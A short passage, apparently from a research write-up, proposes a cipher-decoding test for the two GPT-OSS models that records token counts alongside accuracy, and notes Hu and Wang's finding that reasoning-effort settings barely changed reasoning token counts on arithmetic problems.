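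A new test would therefore need rarer ciphers and longer messages, and should record token counts as well as accuracy. The two GPT-OSS models would be reasonable to start with because they differ in size and have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. But researchers would need to check that the settings change how much the models reason. When Hu and Wang gave both models arithmetic problems, the average number of reasoning tokens was almost the same at every setting.
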